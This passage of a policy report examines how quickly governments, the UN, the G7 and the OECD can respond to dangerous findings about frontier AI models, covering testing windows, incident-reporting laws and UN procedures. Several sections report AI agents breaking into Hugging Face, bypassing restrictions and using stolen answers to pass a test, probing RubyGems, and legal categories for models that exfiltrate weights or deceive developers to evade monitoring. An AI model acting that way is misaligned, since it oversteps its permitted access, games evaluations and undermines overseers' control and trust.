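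A developer that delays a release puts only itself at a disadvantage, because its competitors can release in the meantime. On 29 September, the leaders of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that includes internal controls and an independent external auditor (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The auditor is to assess whether a company's controls work, which is different from testing each new model and gives the auditor no authority over the release date.

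Governments have some influence over releases even without a licensing law. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". That same month the government used export controls to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Customers had already been using Fable 5 for three days, so the pause allowed more time for repairs but not for testing before release.

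A government can also shorten the time another country's testers have. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the United States had reviewed them, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to ensure US systems were secure before partners received the models. After the request, Anthropic limited AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI, Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

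The administration had reversed its position by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers may again give AISI early access, but the decision doesn't require them to. If AISI has to wait for a full 30-day US review, it still has no time before trusted partners get the model. If the partner stage then lasts 14 days, a team that needs 14 days to confirm a finding would finish on the day of the public release. Joint testing by several countries' institutes would avoid this wait only if the developer gave them all access at the start.

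International bodies such as the G7 have no access agreements with developers and no export controls of their own, so they depend on a company or a national government to delay a release while they deliberate. A legal duty to report a finding would let them learn of it sooner, but it would not change the release date.

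## Who must be told of a finding, and how quickly

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model usually doesn't have to tell any government until it releases the model. Reporting rules in the European Union, the United States and China mostly concern incidents, and any deadlines they set fall between 24 hours and 15 days after the developer learns of the incident. None of the rules requires a developer or a government to notify the UN, the OECD or the G7.

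### The rules and their deadlines

The EU has a law, the AI Act, and a code that companies can sign to show that they comply with it. The table uses the July 2026 text of the Act in the European Commission's *Article 52* and the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI). The American rules are state laws: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act. For China, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes the duty as it stood in July 2025.

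| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force | Covers a test result before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk notice | Model reaches the threshold, or the developer learns that it will | 2 weeks | European Commission | August 2025 | No, though the notice may come before release |
| EU Code, Model Report | Release | By the release; the full report can follow up to 15 business days later | EU AI Office | August 2025 | Yes, but possibly only on release day |
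| EU Code, serious incidents | Serious harm or a serious security breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | August 2025 | No |
| SB 53, critical safety incidents | Mostly death, injury or very large damage | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 | No |
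| RAISE Act, critical safety incidents | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority | 1 January 2027 | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, release report | Outsiders get the model for use | Before or at that moment | The public | As above | Yes, but possibly only on release day |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, internal-use summaries | The developer assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of a model | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same two state offices | As above | Yes, for risks from internal use |
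| China, 2023 generative AI regulation | Illegal content | No fixed number of days | Government | August 2023 | No |

The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but developers do not have to comply until January 2027. California's law has applied since the start of 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) describes its terms. Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

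### Test results before a release

The EU's two-week notice is the earliest of these duties. It applies to models that may pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes mainly from the amount of computation used in training. Developers reserve that computation in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold (Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

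Suppose training takes 100 days and the developer knows from the first day that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission receives the notice by day 14, 86 days before training ends. The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. If testers find on day 110 that the model can break into water utilities, the developer does not have to send a second notice.

The Code's Model Report comes closer to covering a finding. In this report, a company explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it supplies an interim one without delay. A company can therefore follow the Code and still leave the office no time to read about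 a finding before release.

California and New York require large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments before or when they "deploy" a model. Both laws define deployment as giving a third party the model for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A limited launch to trusted partners would probably count as deployment. If it does, the summary for a model with a 14-day partner stage, such as GPT-5.6, would be due two weeks before the public release.

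The published summary may still leave out the finding. A developer may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The summary also covers only the assessments the developer made under its own safety framework, so it will not include a danger the developer never tested for.

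These rules can cancel the benefit of a longer testing window. Suppose testers confirm a finding on day 14 of a 30-day window, but the developer doesn't disclose it until release day. The hypothetical body with a standing power needs two days after it receives notice, so its measure would take effect two days after the release instead of eight days before it.

The internal-use summaries could bring a finding to a state office sooner, because they do not depend on a release. But a finding made the day after one summary may not appear in the next for three months. California's law lets officials forward incident reports and employee reports to the federal government, but does not list internal-use summaries among the documents they may forward. New York's law allows its office to share incident reports and summaries with other government bodies.

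SB 53 offers one faster route by protecting employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They could do this on the day of a finding, but the law does not require them to, and outside testers have no reporting duty under either state's law.

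Governments can learn of results earlier through voluntary testing by CAISI and AISI, but if a developer withholds a model, the law does not give them equivalent access.

### Incidents

After an incident, the EU has the shortest deadlines already in force for events that do not immediately threaten lives. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code turns this into numbers:

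- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The first report can be incomplete. The company has to update it at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

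In the water-utility case, no incident deadline applies when testers discover that the model can break into the control systems, because no harm has occurred. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers only events that lead, directly or indirectly, to harms such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious damage to property. If someone later uses the model to shut down a waterworks permanently, the developer has two days to report it.

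An incident can also happen before a model is released. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, and the Code covers a model's whole lifecycle. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Act required OpenAI to do so but may not cover future incidents.

In another case, in May, OpenAI's agents targeted the online software registry RubyGems, and OpenAI did not file a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* (2026) notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to be reportable, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. Outside researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and described the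 agents' tasks as harmless. To make companies less reluctant to report, the Commission has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether that will hold in practice.

The American state laws cover less. California, New York and Illinois share the same definition of a "critical safety incident", and three of its four categories require actual harm. One of the three is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which refers to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

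*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the fourth category to the Hugging Face breach. The models bypassed restrictions and used stolen answers to complete a test, which might count as deception, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. The test was meant to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, so it was arguably not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the three state laws arguably did not require a report. They object that officials need reports to judge such questions, while the laws make the duty to report depend on the answers.

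Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has called its failure to cover the breach a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that OpenAI itself had asked California to strengthen the law (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

If a duty to report test results begins only when a company assesses a risk, it could give the company a reason to assess that risk less thoroughly or not at all. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments to counter this. They would also reserve rapid deadlines for the most severe events, since an urgent report can take staff away from containing the damage.

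China's rule, by contrast, is about what a service produces. Wei and Heim report that companies must tell the government about "illegal content" and give users a channel for reporting problems. A test showing that a model can hack would not seem to trigger the duty to tell the government.

### When a deadline starts to run

All the incident deadlines count from when the developer learns of the incident. Suppose a company's AI agents break into another firm's network on 1 June and the company works out on 21 June that its model was involved. Under the Code, the first report is due on 26 June. If the event also met the American definition, New York's deadline would be 24 June and California's 6 July. Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to 3 would bring the report forward by 12 days, while discovering the intrusion on the first day would bring it forward by 20.

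The laws also differ in how sure the developer must be before the reporting deadline starts to run. California's runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. New York's runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe one has, so the developer cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. The Code likewise covers cases where a developer suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm.

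The Code also tries to shorten the time before a company learns of an incident. Signatories agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report problems to them. This helps when someone outside the company has noticed the damage. In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

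Even a company that knows the facts may not classify them as an incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI's leaders knew of another case, the "wiki incident", weeks before the press reported it. OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because it affected another company, but it regarded the wiki case as closer to a research finding and argued that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web points out that OpenAI has signed the Code, which sets fixed deadlines. The dispute is partly about whether the event was serious enough for those deadlines to apply.

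### How news reaches international bodies

Once a government has a report, it decides whether to pass it on. California's law allows officials to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Office can share confidential information with countries outside the EU if the Commission and member states have signed confidentiality agreements with them.

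The EU takes part in the G7, so the Commission could raise a case there, but it would first have to work out how much of a confidential report it may reveal. The Commission may have little need to consult anyone before acting in Europe. A spokesman said in September that it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model itself in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A warning sent through a US–China channel would reach only the other government.

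A UN advisory group on AI called for a global incident reporting system in 2023, and China's 2025 action plan on AI governance supported sharing information about threats. But Wei and Heim found in July 2025 that no international institution had put incident reporting into effect. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) said it would align its incident monitoring with the OECD's reporting framework where possible. Common categories would make reports easier to compare, but the OECD still would not receive them automatically.

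For now, the OECD relies on its AI Incidents Monitor, which searches the web for media reports and classifies them. It cannot pick up confidential test results or incidents that no journalist has covered. Incident reports in California and New York are exempt from public-records laws, and the states' anonymised annual summaries do not begin until 2027 and 2028. Otherwise, delegates depend on company announcements and voluntary briefings from companies or member governments. The six days of notice in the water-utility example would depend on such cooperation.

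The RubyGems case shows how slow the public route can be. The agents were active there in May, and outside researchers published their account on 11 September, at least 103 days later. If the 81-day body had learned of the case from that account, it would have needed another 75 days to meet, decide and put a measure in force, at least 178 days after the agents were active.

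## How the UN General Assembly and Security Council decide

The UN General Assembly decided in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, and the panel published its first report 647 days later. The UN Security Council can bind every member state within days, but any of its five permanent members can veto a measure. Those members include the United States and China, where developers build nearly all frontier models.

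### How the Assembly makes a resolution

A state or group of states, called the sponsor, writes a draft resolution. On large or contested subjects, the Assembly's president usually appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators to write it instead. Diplomats from the 193 member states then go through the text in informal consultations. After each round, the drafters revise the text and the diplomats ask their capitals for new instructions.

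Most drafts then go to one of six Main Committees, each of which includes all 193 members. The Second Committee, for example, handles economic and development questions. The committees do most of their work between October and early December and pass their drafts to the plenary, the full Assembly meeting that adopts resolutions. In December 2024 the Second Committee alone sent the plenary 39 draft resolutions and two draft decisions, according to the United Nations. If a draft requires new spending, the budget committee must also examine the cost.

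A sponsor can take a draft resolution directly to the General Assembly's plenary, bypassing the Main Committee. The Assembly's rules of procedure generally require only that delegations receive the text by the day before the vote, and most resolutions pass with a simple majority of the states voting for or against. In principle, the Assembly could adopt a resolution about a dangerous model two days after the text was written.

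In practice, the General Assembly spends most of its decision-making time seeking consensus, which its rules do not require. Under the UN Charter, it can recommend action by states but cannot order it, except on internal matters such as the UN budget. Even a state that voted for a recommendation is free to ignore it. Sponsors try to win over the governments whose behaviour they want to change, because outvoting them achieves little. A recommendation to hold back an OpenAI model would matter only if the US government or the company chose to follow it, and a vote of 192 to 1 against the United States would make that less likely.

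The Assembly has more power over the UN's own organisation. It can create a body, appoint its members and assign staff to it without approval from any national parliament. It used this power to set up two UN bodies on AI.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in days

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, on 22 September 2024. Consultations had begun about 20 months earlier, in January 2023, according to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page. In the Compact, governments decided to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They left the details to a later General Assembly resolution, 79/325, on the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* of the two bodies (UN General Assembly, 2025).

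| Step | Date | Days since the previous step | Days since the Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | 22 September 2024 | – | 0 |
| Resolution 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | 338 | 338 |
| Assembly appoints the Panel | 12 February 2026 | 170 | 508 |
| Panel's preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | 139 | 647 |
| First Global Dialogue opens | 6 July 2026 | 5 | 652 |
| Second Global Dialogue | Due in May 2027 | About 300–330 | About 950–980 |

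The schedule of the talks in the United Nations' *Pacto Digital Global* makes it possible to divide up the 338 days before the resolution.

| Stage | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the first consultation | 22 September 2024 – 17 January 2025 | 117 |
| Consultations before a draft existed | 17 January – 19 March | 61 |
| First draft to fourth revision | 19 March – 17 July | 120 |
| Fourth revision to adoption | 17 July – 26 August | 40 |

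About a third of the time passed before the first consultation, including the autumn, when the Main Committees take up much of the delegates' time. Between 17 January and 11 June, the schedule lists 12 meetings with member states, five of them to go through the first draft. More than nine days in ten had no listed meeting, though drafters and diplomats would have been working on the text and consulting their capitals. Longer meetings would therefore have saved little time, but starting sooner and leaving shorter gaps between rounds could have saved months.

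The negotiators also narrowed what the new bodies could discuss by adding an explicit limit to non-military AI in the June version, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the first draft, by the co-facilitators Costa Rica and Spain, asked the Secretary-General to put a secretariat into operation. The final text asks for secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates" and encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute money.

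The draft went straight to the plenary. It would probably have had to wait until the autumn if it had gone through a Main Committee. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, as negotiators had aimed to do throughout the long talks. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The European Union said the consensus showed that the UN was still relevant to fast-moving technology.

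Choosing the Panel took another 170 days. Applications from experts closed 66 days in, on 31 October 2025 (IISD, *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*, 2025). The Secretary-General then had to find 40 people from different regions and disciplines, with no more than two sharing a nationality or an employer, and every candidate had to disclose conflicts of interest. The Assembly appointed them 104 days after applications closed.

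The launch meeting for the Global Dialogue came much sooner. It took place on 25 September 2025, 30 days after the resolution, because the resolution had already set the occasion. Between the resolution and the Panel's preliminary report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together released 12 leading models.

These figures measure how long the UN takes to create institutions. It could probably agree on a short text about one danger faster, and an existing panel can publish without waiting for the Assembly. For a new finding, what the two bodies can do with it matters more than how long they take to create an institution.

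### What the two bodies can do

The Panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The resolution asks them for one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs whenever the Panel considers them necessary. Both must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond. It analyses existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to test models or demand results from developers. The Panel would learn of an AI institute's confidential finding only if someone chose to share it.

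The Global Dialogue brings governments, companies and other groups together for up to two days a year, after which two co-chairs write a non-binding summary. The first Dialogue, in Geneva, ended on 7 July 2026, nine days before Hugging Face announced its breach. A government that wanted to raise the breach at the next Dialogue would have to wait about ten months, compared with an average wait of six months for a yearly meeting.

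The resolution does plan for something more like a negotiation, in which the co-chairs of the second Dialogue consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when members may also reconsider the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. The agreed priorities could help states prepare for later models, but they will come too late for any model released in 2026.

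### From consensus to recorded votes

In 2024 the Assembly adopted two general resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States led the first, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which passed on 21 March after about three months of talks. It had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to the Morning Star, a British newspaper. China led the second, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which passed on 1 July, 102 days later. Neither resolution required a government or developer to do anything, which made it easier for the two rivals to accept each other's wording.

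The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The US delegation said the text could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The next dispute came in February 2026, when the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts for the Panel reached the Assembly. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States and two countries abstaining, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The objection caused no delay, because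 the Assembly voted the same day. A majority can therefore keep a UN institution going without American support, but it does not control what information American companies give that institution.

In November 2026 Russia put a draft on AI governance to the Second Committee, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though Kommersant gives 42 abstentions. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but Kommersant's report appeared when it was still late on the 24th in New York. The draft could pass with the votes of fewer than half of the UN's members because abstentions do not count towards the majority it needed.

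The draft has 13 points. It affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI, supports the Panel and the Dialogue, and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, it also covers technology transfer, digital sovereignty and the gap between rich and poor countries. It was meant to review the two new bodies' first year and confirm that member states supported them.

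Much of the opposition was about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions had taken place. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also described their objections as mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote showed there was no consensus. The United States objected to the content as well, saying the text favoured particular technologies. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue.

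Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate process. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said Russia had removed the most disputed passages during the talks and had not wanted to split the consensus. He accused Western countries of using procedural excuses to delay important decisions. Zambia said it abstained because nobody had secured the money for the poorest countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

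The plenary was due to consider the draft in December. Since the same states sit in both bodies, the committee vote is a good guide to the result. Even if the draft passes, it will not give the UN a new way to respond if an AI model is found to have dangerous capabilities. The vote shows that consensus has become harder to reach. In August 2025 the members agreed on how the Panel and the Dialogue should work, but 15 months later they could not agree on a text welcoming the first year of that work.

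### The Assembly's faster tools

The Assembly can call an emergency special session at 24 hours' notice. A 1950 resolution, *Uniting for Peace*, allows this when a veto has stopped the Security Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Either nine members of the Council or a majority of UN members can request the session.

Members used this procedure after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Russia vetoed a Council resolution the next day. On 27 February the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly through a procedural vote, which Russia could not veto. The session opened the next day, and on 2 March, six days after the invasion, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw. The resolution didn't end the war. The session can resume whenever members ask. The Assembly was still adopting texts in it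 four years later, when 107 countries voted for a Ukrainian draft and the United States abstained, according to Business Magazine's *US abstains from voting on anti-Russian resolution on Ukraine* (2026).

An emergency session would be difficult to justify over an AI test result. Members would have to argue that the result already amounted to a threat to the peace, even though there was no victim or attacker, and that a veto had prevented the Council from dealing with it. An attack carried out with a model would fit the 1950 resolution better. An ordinary plenary meeting is a more realistic way to take up a test result. The Assembly's regular session lasts all year, so the president can schedule a meeting in any month, and the main obstacle is agreeing on a text.

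During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Assembly also adopted resolutions without meeting. From 27 March 2020, its president could send members a draft and give them at least 72 hours to object, and the draft passed if nobody did. A resolution calling for global solidarity against the virus passed this way on 2 April, 22 days after the World Health Organization described the outbreak as a pandemic. A rival Russian draft failed because several members objected.

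This silence procedure avoids the wait for a meeting but lets any member block a text, which no member can do alone in an ordinary Assembly vote. It suits uncontroversial messages, such as a request that states share information about a new kind of attack. A text that gave the UN a larger role in AI would probably fail within the 72 hours, because the United States has objected to the Panel and the Dialogue.

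### The Panel's brief on AI agents

The thematic brief is the only one of these faster tools that the UN has used for frontier AI. The Panel published its first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief examines the Hugging Face breach and what OpenAI's agents had done in the company's tests since May.

The Panel's brief came out 67 days after Hugging Face announced the breach, 62 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in it, and between 113 and 143 days after the first events in May. The Panel drew on both companies' disclosures and on an independent investigation by METR, so it could not have finished before these were published. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 while the Panel was working.

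Sixty-seven days is fast for an international scientific body. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI saved time by publishing an advance unedited version, and its findings need no approval from governments, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). But the brief completes only the notice stage. If the Assembly had opened talks the same day and taken as long as it did over resolution 79/325, it would have adopted a text on 25 August 2027.

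The Panel concluded that stopping this activity did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is a reason to give that task to an international body. In keeping with its mandate, the Panel made no recommendations but described methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power that governments might consider.

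Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel drew the wrong lesson by treating a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model and neglecting the established tool of corporate liability. They also question the choice of this incident for a first brief and criticise the Panel as opaque. The Panel acknowledged that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity practices, but it considered the agents' own goals the graver concern. The researchers' diagnosis points to legal penalties for companies, while the Panel's points to better control of the models. The Assembly would take even longer to decide if it waited for experts to agree on the diagnosis.

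### What the Security Council can do

The Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Every member keeps a representative available in New York, so the Council can meet within hours. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. If the Council determines that a situation threatens international peace, it can order sanctions and other measures without getting the Assembly's approval or waiting for states to ratify them.

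A Security Council resolution needs nine votes in favor and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member that dislikes a text but doesn't want to block it can abstain. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, such as whether to discuss a subject, so none of them can keep AI off the agenda by itself.

The Council's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows how quickly it can act when the permanent members agree. Resolution 1368, adopted the next day, condemned the attacks and recognised the right of self-defence, but it set no detailed obligations. Resolution 1373 followed on 28 September, 17 days after the attacks. It required all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze the assets of terrorists, and report within 90 days on what they had done. The obligations applied immediately, but many countries had to pass laws before their courts and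 banks could act on them.

The longest testing window now offered for a frontier model is 30 days. If testers found a problem on day 14, 16 days would remain, so a measure that took 17 days, as resolution 1373 did, would arrive the day after the release. Its 90-day reporting deadline would fall 91 days after the release. That is soon enough if open-weight models need four months to catch up, but a month too late if they need two.

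In late November 2026, Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft executive, told the Security Council that the median time from the discovery of a security weakness to a working attack was now under 24 hours, EconoTimes reported. Even a resolution adopted within a day, as Resolution 1368 was, would come too late to stop the first attacks on a newly discovered weakness. The Council could still order states to prepare in advance for whole classes of attack.

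### The Council's meetings on AI

The Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, at Britain's initiative. The briefers were Secretary-General António Guterres, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China wanted the UN to play the central role in setting principles for AI. The United States said that no country should use AI to censor or repress people. The meeting ended without a resolution.

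In September 2025 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, used his country's month in the Council presidency to hold an open debate. Guterres briefed the Council again, as did the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi. Bengio warned that scientists did not know how to build AI systems that would reliably follow instructions, and asked governments for substantial oversight. Choi was more concerned that a few companies controlled the technology, and called for smaller models that more countries could build.

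This meeting also produced no resolution, and the governments were further apart than in 2023. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control" over AI and dismissed talk of existential risks as a danger to progress. China urged countries to reach a consensus on global governance. France said the technology had to serve peace and the common good, and pointed to the Global Partnership on AI, which it had launched with Canada. Much of the debate was about weapons, and Poland's president proposed that the Council lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict.

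France convened the Security Council's next meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, with its foreign minister in the chair. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Bengio, by then a co-chair of the Scientific Panel, attended. The Panel had published its brief two days earlier. The Council can meet within hours, but this meeting came 69 days after Hugging Face announced the breach. It took place during the week when world leaders gather in New York. AI was mentioned in 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's general debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

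France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise they could use for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. That risk was the basis for bringing AI to the Council, which deals with threats to international peace and has no general mandate over technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation describes the American and Chinese positions as opposites. The meeting was a briefing, held to hear speakers and exchange views, and no binding measure on frontier models is known to have followed.

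The United States objects to global governance, but it might still want the Security Council to act if testers found that a Chinese open-weight model could help people make a biological weapon. China could then veto the resolution. If the model were American, the roles would be reversed. A binding resolution against a Chinese or American model therefore needs at least an abstention from the developer's own government.

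That government can usually act faster alone, as the United States did with its export controls on Fable 5. A Council resolution would add more where one government's powers do not reach, for example by requiring every state to screen orders for synthetic DNA before a dangerous capability spreads. Such a resolution would also be easier to pass because it would not single out a company or its home country.

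## How the G7, the OECD and AI summits decide

The G7 can issue a joint statement on the day a crisis begins, but it took 163 days to agree on a voluntary code for AI developers. None of the G7, the OECD or the AI summits can order a developer to do anything.

### The G7's working year

The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. According to the French Foreign Ministry, the group has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat. One member holds the presidency from January to December, hosts the meetings and provides the resources for the group's work. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that ministers and the leaders' personal envoys, called sherpas, negotiate initiatives before the yearly leaders' summit. The members decide by consensus, so any of them can keep a sentence out of a joint text.

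France took over the G7 presidency on 1 January 2026. The sherpas first met on 20–23 January, according to the G7 Research Group's *Analysis on the 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026). Digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, the leaders met in Évian on 15–17 June, and the digital ministers met again online on 20 October.

The G7's meeting dates change with the host country. Under Canada's presidency, the G7 digital ministers (2025) met in Montréal on 9 December, in the presidency's last month. Their next meeting came 171 days later, and the one after that came another 144 days later. A finding that arrived on a random day in that period would have waited about 79 days on average for the next meeting, almost as long as the 81-day body needs for its whole procedure.

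### The Hiroshima AI Process in days

The G7's main work on advanced AI is the Hiroshima AI Process, which leaders launched at their 2023 summit in Japan. It produced a set of principles and a code of conduct for developers. The count in the table starts on 20 May 2023, the date of the leaders' communiqué.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step | Days since the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders launch the process | 20 May 2023 | – | 0 |
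| Ministers agree on an outline of the principles | 7 September 2023 | 110 | 110 |
| Leaders issue the principles and the code | 30 October 2023 | 53 | 163 |
| Ministers in Trento take up monitoring | 15 March 2024 | 137 | 300 |
| OECD launches the reporting framework | 7 February 2025 | 329 | 629 |
| First reports due | 15 April 2025 | 67 | 696 |
| OECD launches version 2.0 | 28 May 2026 | 408 | 1,104 |
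| Leaders' texts at Évian omit the process | 17 June 2026 | 20 | 1,124 |

Ministers spent little time on the code. Their online meeting in September 2023 lasted one hour, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要*. Officials had prepared the text over the summer, and Japan wanted a result before its presidency ended. Developers are asked to test their models, protect the weights and report incidents, but compliance is voluntary, so no parliament had to approve the code.

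After releasing the code, the G7 took another 466 days to launch a framework for reporting on whether companies followed it, nearly three times as long as the code itself had taken. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) explains that the G7 asked the OECD in 2024 to design a way of monitoring companies that had chosen to apply the code. The OECD ran a pilot in the middle of that year. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, ministers had resolved to finish by the end of 2024, but the framework launched 38 days late.

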